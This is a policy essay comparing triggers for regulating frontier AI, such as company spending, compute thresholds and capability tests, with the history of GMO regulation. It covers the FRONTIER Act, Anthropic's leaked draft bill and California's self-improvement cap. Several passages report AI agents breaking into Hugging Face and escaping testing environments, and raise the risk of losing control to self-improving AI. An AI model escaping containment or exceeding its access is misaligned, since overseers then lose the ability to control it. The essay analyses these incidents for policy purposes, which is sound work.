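The law would also not have to define what counts as a new model. Companies continually fine-tune, combine and update models, so a duty to publish a report for each new one depends on deciding which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a company to disclose at regular intervals any major new capabilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or deploying, with extra disclosures before particularly risky decisions.

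The entity-based proposal leaves open how strict the duties should be. A law might require only disclosure, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or, at the strictest, the kind of licensing and constant inspection that governs nuclear power plants.

### A large firm with small models, and a small firm with a dangerous one

Two hypothetical companies show what the proposal covers and misses. The first has spent $4 billion a year on advanced AI for three years and earned $2 billion a year. It has trained thirty models, the largest with 6 × 10^25 operations. None is outstanding alone, but the company uses thousands of copies together for its own research, and as a group they are very good at finding software flaws.

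The second company has forty employees and spends $8 million a year. Its only model, trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, is unusually good at helping users make a pathogen more infectious.

The $1 billion trigger covers the first company, including the teams of small models that a test of each model alone would underestimate, but it misses the second company. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, an entity-based law would still be needed but might not be adequate, and they have no very good answer for the rest. If only a few smaller companies had a particular dangerous ability, legislators could write a separate entity-based law for them. If many did, the government might have to restrict who may possess such models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more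 confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

A company might also try to avoid the rules by splitting into several firms that each spend $900 million. This seems the lesser problem, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat firms under common control as one, and a sudden split would be obvious with so few companies working at the frontier.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

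Two members of the US House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have since proposed two texts that depend partly on a company's size. They published the first, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026 (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*), the same figure as in California's SB 53. All frontier developers would have had to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, while large ones would also have needed a published safety framework and audits by federally licensed organisations (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

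In July Obernolte introduced a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as H.R. 9925. It has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include a company's affiliates, so splitting up a company is less useful for avoiding them.

| Tier | Test | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model at release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
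| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Registration, a safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation of whether the company's precautions are adequate |

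Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte that tying coverage to research and development spending would spare start-ups. The upper tiers do depend on spending, but a company must pass the compute test before it can reach them. The first invented company meets both financial tests for the top tier, with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in spending over three years, but it would have no duties under the bill because none of its models took more than 10^26 operations.

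The revenue test creates another gap. A research company could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model above the compute threshold and sell nothing. It might be among the most advanced developers in the world, but without $50 million in revenue it would have only the basic duties. A test based on spending alone would cover it. The definition of spending also includes money for security and evaluation, so a company close to the spending threshold could cross it by spending more on safety.

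The bill is weakest on keeping its thresholds up to date. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review them at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. Congress would have to pass another law to cover efficient models like those Anthropic's Sam McCandlish described.

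The FRONTIER Act does better than SB 53 on incidents because its definition includes loss of control of a frontier model even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face if at least one of the models was above the compute threshold. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the incident Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, wanted to add language on containment.

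The bill treats AI developers more like banks than like drug makers. It mostly regulates how a company manages risk and does not require approval for each model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise the company would decide whether to release a model. ARI, an advocacy group, objects to leaving that decision with companies that have a strong incentive to release risky systems. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers the bill's reliance on licensed assessors to detailed technical standards that Congress would have to keep rewriting.

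The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it was still pending in September.

### Which state laws would survive

The choice of trigger in the two House texts also divides power between Washington and the states. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the June draft would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". SB 53 targets development, but a law on uses, such as Colorado's, does not obviously do so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

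The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan says the ban targets the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that states could still regulate the use and deployment of AI. A permanent ban makes gaps in the federal trigger more serious. The first invented company, for example, would have no federal duties, and states could not add their own in the three areas the ban covers.

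### Anthropic's draft and the 10^25 line

Anthropic wants a lower compute threshold. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rigorous testing and auditing of the most advanced models, and for the government to be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The company later turned its ideas into a draft bill for a few congressional offices. The draft leaked in October, and Gold (2026) described the company as on the defensive in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*.

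The draft would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, using the same number as the EU's AI Act. To block a model above that line, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court and support the request with an independent evaluator's assessment, according to Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). The model would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

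Critics objected to both stages. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the compute line covered too much. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. Safety advocates thought the test for blocking was too narrow. Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised revisions. Cimino said they would include the parts that override state law, and that it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds, which Anthropic had copied from California.

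Sacks has a point about cost. By Heim and Koessler's 2024 figures, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chip time. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the price is now a little over $3 million and will fall below $1 million by the end of 2030, so a fixed threshold would cover more small developers each year. "Most of Silicon Valley" still seems an exaggeration, because most start-ups build on other companies' models and never train one that large.

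In late November Sacks added that the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, which he put at around 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His comparison uses the largest training runs, but McCandlish's figures suggest that some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were much closer to the threshold.

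McCandlish replied that the lower threshold would burden Anthropic more than most developers. That is a good answer to the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals and spare itself, but it does not address Sacks's concern about small companies. Anthropic may have more models above the threshold than anyone else, yet the same $2 million in compliance costs would hurt a start-up far more.

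A company test could address much of that concern. In his October post, Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", which is close to an argument for an entity-based trigger. If Congress kept the FRONTIER Act's tiers and lowered only its compute threshold to 10^25, a start-up above the new threshold would have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a registered framework or an auditor.

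The table compares the triggers using the two invented companies.

| Trigger | Large company with many small models | Small company with one dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion a year in spending (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Covered, with all its models | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Not covered |
| 10^25 operations, as in Anthropic's draft | Covered for its larger models | Not covered |
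| Dangerous capability in a single model | Probably not covered | Covered once somebody tests the model |

Only the capability trigger covers the small company, and it works only if the company has to test its model or an outsider happens to test it. The 2023 executive order's lower threshold for biological models might also have covered the company if it had trained the model mainly on DNA or protein sequences.

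### When the process is the danger

On 7 December 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which concerns recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds its own successors. According to Focal News, it would cap the share of computing power that the largest AI companies may use for this work, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The California Office of Emergency Services would adjust both limits every quarter. Companies would also have to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they use for safety and for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the figures.

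Becker's bill regulates how companies make AI, but for a different reason from a compute threshold or the EU's rules on gene editing. Those rules use the process as a proxy for a risky product, so they wrongly treat an edited tomato as risky even when it is identical to a conventional one. Supporters of Becker's bill think the process itself is dangerous, because AI systems might improve one another faster than people can check the results. The company would have taken that risk even if the final model turned out to be harmless. Similarly, a factory that uses explosive solvents needs fire precautions even if its paint is safe. The scientists at Asilomar had a similar concern about bacteria escaping during experiments.

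If the danger lies in the process, deciding whether a cap on self-improvement is justified requires evidence about whether people can still understand and stop the work while it is going on. Evidence about finished models isn't enough. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), a report based on a release from the governor's office, mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments, and a warning that self-improvement could leave people unable to see or control how AI develops. The escapes are good evidence that companies can lose control of models before release. They are weaker evidence about self-improvement, because a model can escape from a test without anyone having attempted self-improvement.

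Setting the cap as a share of computing power also favours large companies. Under a 10% cap, a company that performs 10^28 operations a year could use 10^27 for self-improvement, while a company a tenth of its size could use only 10^26. If the larger company doubled its computing power to serve more customers, and the added chips counted towards the total, its allowance would double too. A cap set at a fixed number of operations would avoid this. The quarterly review would at least let officials adjust the cap faster than thresholds can change under the FRONTIER Act or SB 53.

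Officials would also have to decide which work counts. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, or letting an agent run experiments and select the best results. Safety research is also hard to classify, because an AI system that finds a better way to monitor its successor is arguably improving the successor. Lorica also doubts proposals that would require months of public use before a company could use a model for its own research, because customers don't give a model access to a laboratory's training systems. A waiting period would be more useful if evaluators spent it testing the model with the tools it would have inside the company.

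The bill's trigger is entity-based and unusually narrow. Becker said it would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them. A ranking adjusts automatically as the industry changes, whereas a spending threshold needs revision. But a company can't tell from its own accounts whether it is fifth or sixth, and the sixth may be almost as advanced. The state would need a measure of speed that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

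Other proposals would stop the process entirely, at least temporarily. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package, introduced the same day as Becker's bill, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna planned a bill in Congress to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. The definition matters even more under a ban than under a cap, because a company that misjudges what counts as self-improvement could commit a crime by letting an agent clean up its training code.

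Bonta said he did not expect Congress to pass a law like the one Becker proposed, but Congress could still block some or all of Becker's bill. The June House draft would probably have blocked the whole bill, because the bill targets the development of models. The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban appears to leave room for the cap and the waiting period, but it could block the monthly reports and independent checks that California would need to enforce those limits.

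## How far the lessons from biotechnology apply to AI

The table compares the nine cases. Some AI entries describe possible events rather than recorded ones, because Colorado's law does not apply until January 2027 and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

| Case | Stated principle | Actual trigger | Missed | Caught needlessly | How the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US engineered plants (part 340) | Regulate products by their risks | DNA from a plant pest | Herbicide-tolerant bluegrass | Red-flowered marigold, until October 2026 | Agency rules, which courts can annul |
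| EU modified plants | Caution about new techniques | Technique, with older methods exempt | Herbicide-tolerant sunflowers bred by mutagenesis | Tomato with a tiny edited deletion, until 2028 | New laws; the Commission can now amend the equivalence test |
| Canadian novel traits | Regulate traits, whatever the method | A new trait that could do harm; always foreign DNA or a new herbicide tolerance | A harmful trait that its breeder thinks is harmless | A harmless inserted gene | Mostly agency guidance |
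| EU AI Act | Regulate according to risk | Listed uses; 10^25 operations for the top tier of models | A strong model distilled from a larger one | A model above the line but well behind the frontier | The Commission can amend the list and the threshold |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Protect people from unfair decisions | Technology that materially influences a listed decision | Most risks of ranking hospital patients by urgency | Perhaps a simple points formula | The legislature, with rules from the attorney general |
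| 2023 US executive order | Watch dangerous general models | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Efficient frontier models, had it lasted | Biological models too small for its own definition | The Commerce Department, until revocation in 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Transparency about catastrophic risk | 10^26 operations; revenue for extra duties | The break-in at Hugging Face | A weak model above the threshold | The Legislature, with yearly advice |
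| Company frameworks | Match safeguards to dangerous abilities | Test results, or failure to rule an ability out | The models that broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not rated Critical | Biologists' legitimate questions | The company decides |
| FRONTIER Act | Oversee the largest developers | A model above 10^26 operations, then revenue and spending | A large company with many smaller models | A start-up with one inefficient model | An official who can raise thresholds but not lower them |

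The crop rows contain more actual false alarms than the AI rows, but this is weak evidence that AI rules are better targeted. Crop regulators have had decades to accumulate false alarms, and an AI company that files an unnecessary report has little reason to publicise it.

### Problems that recur

In most of these cases, what triggers regulation in practice differs from the stated principle. American officials said they regulated plants by their traits but looked for pest DNA. The top tier of the EU's AI Act legally depends on capability, but a model usually comes to the Commission's attention because of the number of operations used to train it. Even Canada, which stayed closest to its principle, now reviews every plant with foreign DNA. The principles are about risk, but officials can't observe risk when deciding whether a law applies, so they use something they can observe.

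The gap does less damage if someone can act when the proxy is wrong. APHIS and the European Commission both have the power to do this, but they can use it only if an official notices the case.

Numerical limits attract disputes because somebody is always just above them. French and European scientists argued over a limit of 20 genetic changes, and Anthropic and David Sacks argued over one of 10^25 operations. Vaguer tests also produce borderline cases, but the people being regulated judge these in private and may do so in their own favour. A Canadian breeder has to decide whether a trait is novel, and a Colorado employer whether a ranking materially influenced a hiring decision.

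Definitions also go out of date as technology changes, and this happens faster in AI than in biotechnology. The pest-DNA test was 24 years old when the bluegrass revealed its weakness. The threshold of 10^26 operations was about three years old when Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below it.

Some cases now involve both AI and biotechnology. *The use of AI in biotechnology is changing faster than the rules* (Francek, 2026) discusses viruses that researchers designed with AI to kill antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Laws written for a single technology may handle such cases badly. A bill to replace parts of New Zealand's 30-year-old regulatory framework has stalled because of disagreement within the governing coalition.

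### GMOs as a "precautionary tale"

*Genetically Modified Organisms*, a Stanford paper subtitled "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance", opens with a description that would fit either biotechnology or AI. In it, mostly American companies bring a long-awaited invention to market. Most scientists and policy elites think its products are safe, but some commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe.

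The political part of this parallel has held up well. European rules led to a trade dispute over crops and to fears of a similar conflict over AI.

The claim that the public is more afraid than experts are fits AI less well than biotechnology. The US National Academies' 2016 review supports it for the modified crops then on sale. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both tightened safeguards because they thought their own models might be dangerous, despite a commercial interest in finding them safe. Better communication might help where public fear exceeds expert concern, but it can't settle a disagreement among experts.

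### Did breeders dodge the EU's rules?

Wang and colleagues argue, by contrast, that rules about technique encourage companies to switch techniques. They say that seed producers responded to EU law by turning to radiation and mutagenic chemicals. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as GMOs. They call such responses "perverse innovations", a term from the legal scholar Dan Burk, and expect AI companies to respond in the same way, by designing systems that fall outside technical definitions.

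The crop history only partly supports this. Breeders had used mutagenesis since the 1950s, and EU legislators deliberately exempted it. Pioneer also had to take its canola through Canadian review, even though the crop was produced by mutagenesis. The EU exemption favoured mutant crops, but their existence doesn't show that breeders developed them to escape the law.

Evasion may not be the main problem for compute thresholds either, because as training becomes more efficient, capable models can fall below a fixed threshold even if nobody is trying to avoid it. The paper also warns that compute thresholds could cover harmless climate models. The EU and California have avoided this by limiting their thresholds to general-purpose models.

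Wang and colleagues would still allow a technical trigger under three conditions: rules on uses cannot deal with the risk, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits exceed its harms. The EU's full GMO rules for a tomato missing five DNA letters seem to fail this test, because any danger would come from the deletion, not the editing tool. Screening the most capable models for help with biological weapons is much more likely to pass, and Wang and colleagues cite catastrophic harm as a reason to act early. But the conditions deal more with when to use a technical trigger than with how accurate it must be, so compute could still be a poor way to choose which models to screen, even if a severe risk justifies screening early.

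### Australia's gene law as a model for AI

In *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* (2025), Yusoff wants Australia to borrow from its Gene Technology Act when it regulates AI in health care. The Act prohibits all work with GMOs, including making or possessing them, unless the work falls into a permitted category. Before licensing a release, the regulator prepares a risk assessment of 40 to 80 pages with advice from a technical committee, but does not consider the product's benefits.

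Yusoff contrasts this "process trigger" with what the article calls the AI Act's "product trigger", using both terms in a slightly unusual sense. A process trigger applies from the first laboratory work, while a product trigger applies when a product is about to enter the market, whatever its traits. Yusoff argues that review should begin during development because biotechnology and AI both carry risks nobody can list in advance, and that an independent regulator should do it because companies have an interest in finding little risk.

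The escape of OpenAI agents from an internal test is good evidence for starting regulation early. The argument for an independent regulator also looks sound, given how freely companies have revised their own frameworks. But the Australian system may struggle to cope with the number of AI products. Since 2001 the regulator has assessed 944 applications in the two main licensing streams, or about 40 a year. If each of Australia's around 650 AI companies applied once a year, the regulator would receive about sixteen times as many. Many companies would presumably update their products more often than that.

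Yusoff acknowledges the problem and suggests leaving much of the work to committees inside hospitals and companies, as Australia does for low-risk gene technology. Australia's 231 committees have handled most of nearly 15,000 low-risk projects since 2001, which is fewer than three projects per committee per year. A hospital committee that had to consider every new AI tool and update would probably be much busier. Committees inside AI companies might also feel the pressure that METR's Rif Saurous described among outside auditors.

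The article accepts that such a protective system would probably curb innovation, and treats this as secondary if the goal is to protect rights. But in health care, curbing innovation can also harm patients, because delaying a diagnostic tool may lead to missed diagnoses. A regulator that ignores benefits can't weigh those missed diagnoses against the tool's errors.

### Is AI a product?

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht argues that policy should target inputs, such as computing power, and the companies that build AI. He uses "product regulation" to mean judging AI by its outputs and effects, whether through liability or rules for each field. This is a third meaning of "product", which includes use-based rules such as Colorado's.

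Leicht begins with trade-offs. The general knowledge that makes a model a good tutor for children can also make it useful to criminals, and regulators who look only for harms cannot take the tutoring into account. This is a fair criticism of Australia's gene law, but not of all product regulation. Drug regulators weigh benefits against side effects, which they can do because each drug treats a stated condition. A general-purpose model has no such stated use, so Leicht's point is stronger for these models than for medical software.

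He also argues that autonomous agents break the link between a tool and its user, because neither the user nor the developer can predict in detail what an agent will do. The break-in at Hugging Face is an example. But the law can hold people responsible for actions they did not predict, as when employers are liable for what their employees do. Autonomy is more a reason to be careful about strict liability than a reason to stop regulating outcomes, because strict liability applies even to a developer who took reasonable care.

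Leicht's best point is about effects that build up across many products. If smartphones harmed teenagers' mental health, he writes, no review of a single phone or app would have caught it. The Alberta canola that accumulated several herbicide tolerances is a similar case, because officials had assessed each variety separately. But a rule about breeding technique would not have prevented this either, since the problem came from how farmers used the varieties together. Regulating inputs may therefore not fix this weakness in product review.

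He is right that product rules miss models used inside a company when those rules apply only once a product reaches the market. But his objection doesn't apply to capability rules that cover development, such as OpenAI's rules for Critical models. He admits that his alternative would allow more scams, some job losses and other preventable harms. For example, a rule about computing power won't help someone whom a bank's model wrongly refuses a loan.

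### Differences between plants and models

A plant's traits are mostly fixed when it goes on sale. Crossing can combine them, but nobody can add a new trait to wheat already growing in a field. A model can gain abilities after release from new tools, longer reasoning or further training. A single assessment before release is therefore less reliable for AI, whether capability, use or training process triggers it. This favours rules that cover a company's work over time. However, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, while pollen and seed keep spreading. Published weights can also keep spreading, so they need more caution before release.

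Crops have few uses, mainly food, feed, fibre and fuel. Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* points out that gene editing is much more versatile, with applications in industry, farming, drug development and gene therapy. In this respect, a general-purpose AI model is more like gene editing than like any one crop. This weakens the case for a single approval that covers everything a model might do, and strengthens the case for separate rules on sensitive uses. Such rules do not help with dangers that arise before anyone has chosen a use.

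The difference that most favours a process trigger for AI is that large training runs are easier to detect than gene edits. An inspector may be unable to tell an edited plant from a conventional one, and companies need not reveal which edited plants farmers are growing, according to a market survey published by FOEN, Switzerland's environment office. The compute used to train an AI model is also hard to infer from the finished model, but a company can't easily hide a large training run from its cloud provider or electricity supplier. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^25 operations would occupy about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for three months, whereas a plant laboratory can make a small edit with ordinary equipment.

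This advantage may not last. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the same capability would take about 450 of those chips after three years, and inspectors would have many more places to look. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats compute as only one tool of governance, alongside performance standards and rules on training data, methods and staff. These other tools become more important as chips become a weaker signal.

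The two fields also differ in their record of harm. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* cites Paul Berg's statement that researchers had worked with recombinant DNA since Asilomar without any major reported incident. The National Academies' review was also reassuring about the safety of eating modified crops. Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth use the long safety record of plant and animal breeding to argue that regulators should disregard process. AI developers can't argue this, because their agents have already broken into outside systems. This justifies more precaution for AI than for edited crops. But the break-in resulted from what the models could do and how poorly OpenAI had contained them, so it doesn't specifically support compute thresholds.

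Crop regulators can also compare a new plant with conventional ones, whereas AI regulators have no long-accepted conventional AI to use as a baseline. The control group in Anthropic's weapons trial was a sensible baseline for that danger, but it provides no baseline for an agent's ability to escape control. Regulators would find it hard to apply a test of equivalence to AI without first deciding what the model should be equivalent to.

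The pace of AI development makes all of this harder. Australia must review its gene technology scheme at least every five years, and in 2025 it was still implementing a review that began in 2017. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest training run will use about a thousand times more compute after five years. A review schedule that suits crops, which take more than a decade to develop, would leave an AI threshold out of date for most of the time between reviews.

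### Public trust in Europe

According to Wang and colleagues, the EU's GMO law was meant to address public concern about health risks. It is hard to tell whether the law reassured people or confirmed their suspicions.

Opinion had begun to turn against GM food before the stricter rules and labels of the early 2000s, so they can't have caused that change. *Not Invented Here #5*, from the IEA, a free-market think tank, blames campaigners in the 1990s, including Greenpeace, which criticised Monsanto's transgenic crops during the mad cow crisis of 1996. The new rules did not quickly reverse the change either. In 2005, 54% of people in an EU survey agreed that GM food was dangerous, according to GMWatch's *GM food is dangerous say majority of Europeans* (2005). A Greenpeace statement in GMWatch's *Eurobarometer* (2010) put opposition at 58% in a 2007 survey and 61% in 2010.

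Later surveys seem to show that concern about GM ingredients fell steeply. The Genetic Literacy Project, a site that supports biotechnology, reports a drop from 66% in 2010 to 27% in 2019. GMWatch, which opposes GM crops, replied that officials who believed Europeans had stopped worrying were deluding themselves.

Part of the fall may come from the wording of the question. Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2025) asked 26,370 people which food topics they had heard of, then which of those concerned them most, and 25% chose GM ingredients. Someone who worries about ten topics may name only the worst few, so this result is not comparable with older surveys that measured each worry separately. When people described their food worries in their own words, only 6% mentioned GMOs or biotechnology.

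Only 37% of respondents had heard of new biotechnology such as gene editing, and 9% chose it as a concern. That is roughly a quarter of those who had heard of it, compared with about 42% for GM ingredients. Concern about gene editing could therefore rise as more people learn of it.

Concern about GMOs was modest in 2025 even though the EU's process rules still applied to gene-edited plants, so such rules evidently don't keep fear high indefinitely. But the rules may not be the reason concern was low. EU farmers grow few modified crops, and people may have stopped worrying about them because they rarely encounter them.

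### What labels do

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, found that people in places with mandatory labels are "more critical of the technology". Governments are more likely to require labels where the public is already hostile, so this finding does not show that labels make people critical.

Evidence from the United States suggests that labeling GM food does little harm to public opinion of it. In a 2018 study covered by Fortune, the economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that opposition to GM food fell by about 19% in Vermont after the state required labels. A national label became mandatory in January 2022, and Cornell researchers found essentially no change in sales data, according to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni in GeekWire. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* reports a similar result among students, even those with negative attitudes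 to GMOs.

People still want genetically modified food to be labelled. *Willingness to Pay for Enhanced Mandatory Labelling of Genetically Modified Soybean Oil* cites polls in which at least 90% of Americans supported labels. It also reports that participants in a public discussion of modified salmon in British Columbia demanded labels and strongly distrusted the existing oversight. For people who distrust the oversight, a label partly substitutes for confidence in the regulator.

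Reassurance from experts is not a reliable alternative. Faunalytics' *What Can GMOs Teach Us About Cultured Meat?* reports that scientifically sound attempts to explain away fears in France only increased them, and that fear of corporate control made matters worse. *Understanding Acceptance of Genome-Edited Crops and Foods*, a 2026 survey of Italian adults, found that people who trusted science had more favourable attitudes to gene editing, but among people with similar attitudes, those who trusted science more were less willing to buy edited food.

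Etzioni expects the backlash against AI-written text to fade, as it did with GM food, because readers can't tell the difference, the product is cheap, and voluntary labels serve those who care. He would judge AI by the harm its output does, not by how it was made. That standard is plausible for a paragraph that a model has polished. But his evidence from crops is weaker than it looks. Farmers plant 96% of American soybean acres with herbicide-tolerant varieties, and that figure reflects their choices more than shoppers' consent. The comparison also doesn't extend to fears about autonomous agents, which a label on a chatbot would not address.

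The EU's gene-editing reform will provide a better test of whether process rules support public trust. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the reform will require consumers to adjust their view of the risks. In 2025, 69% of Europeans trusted EU institutions for information on food risks. Surveys after the reform applies in July 2028 can show whether that trust has declined.
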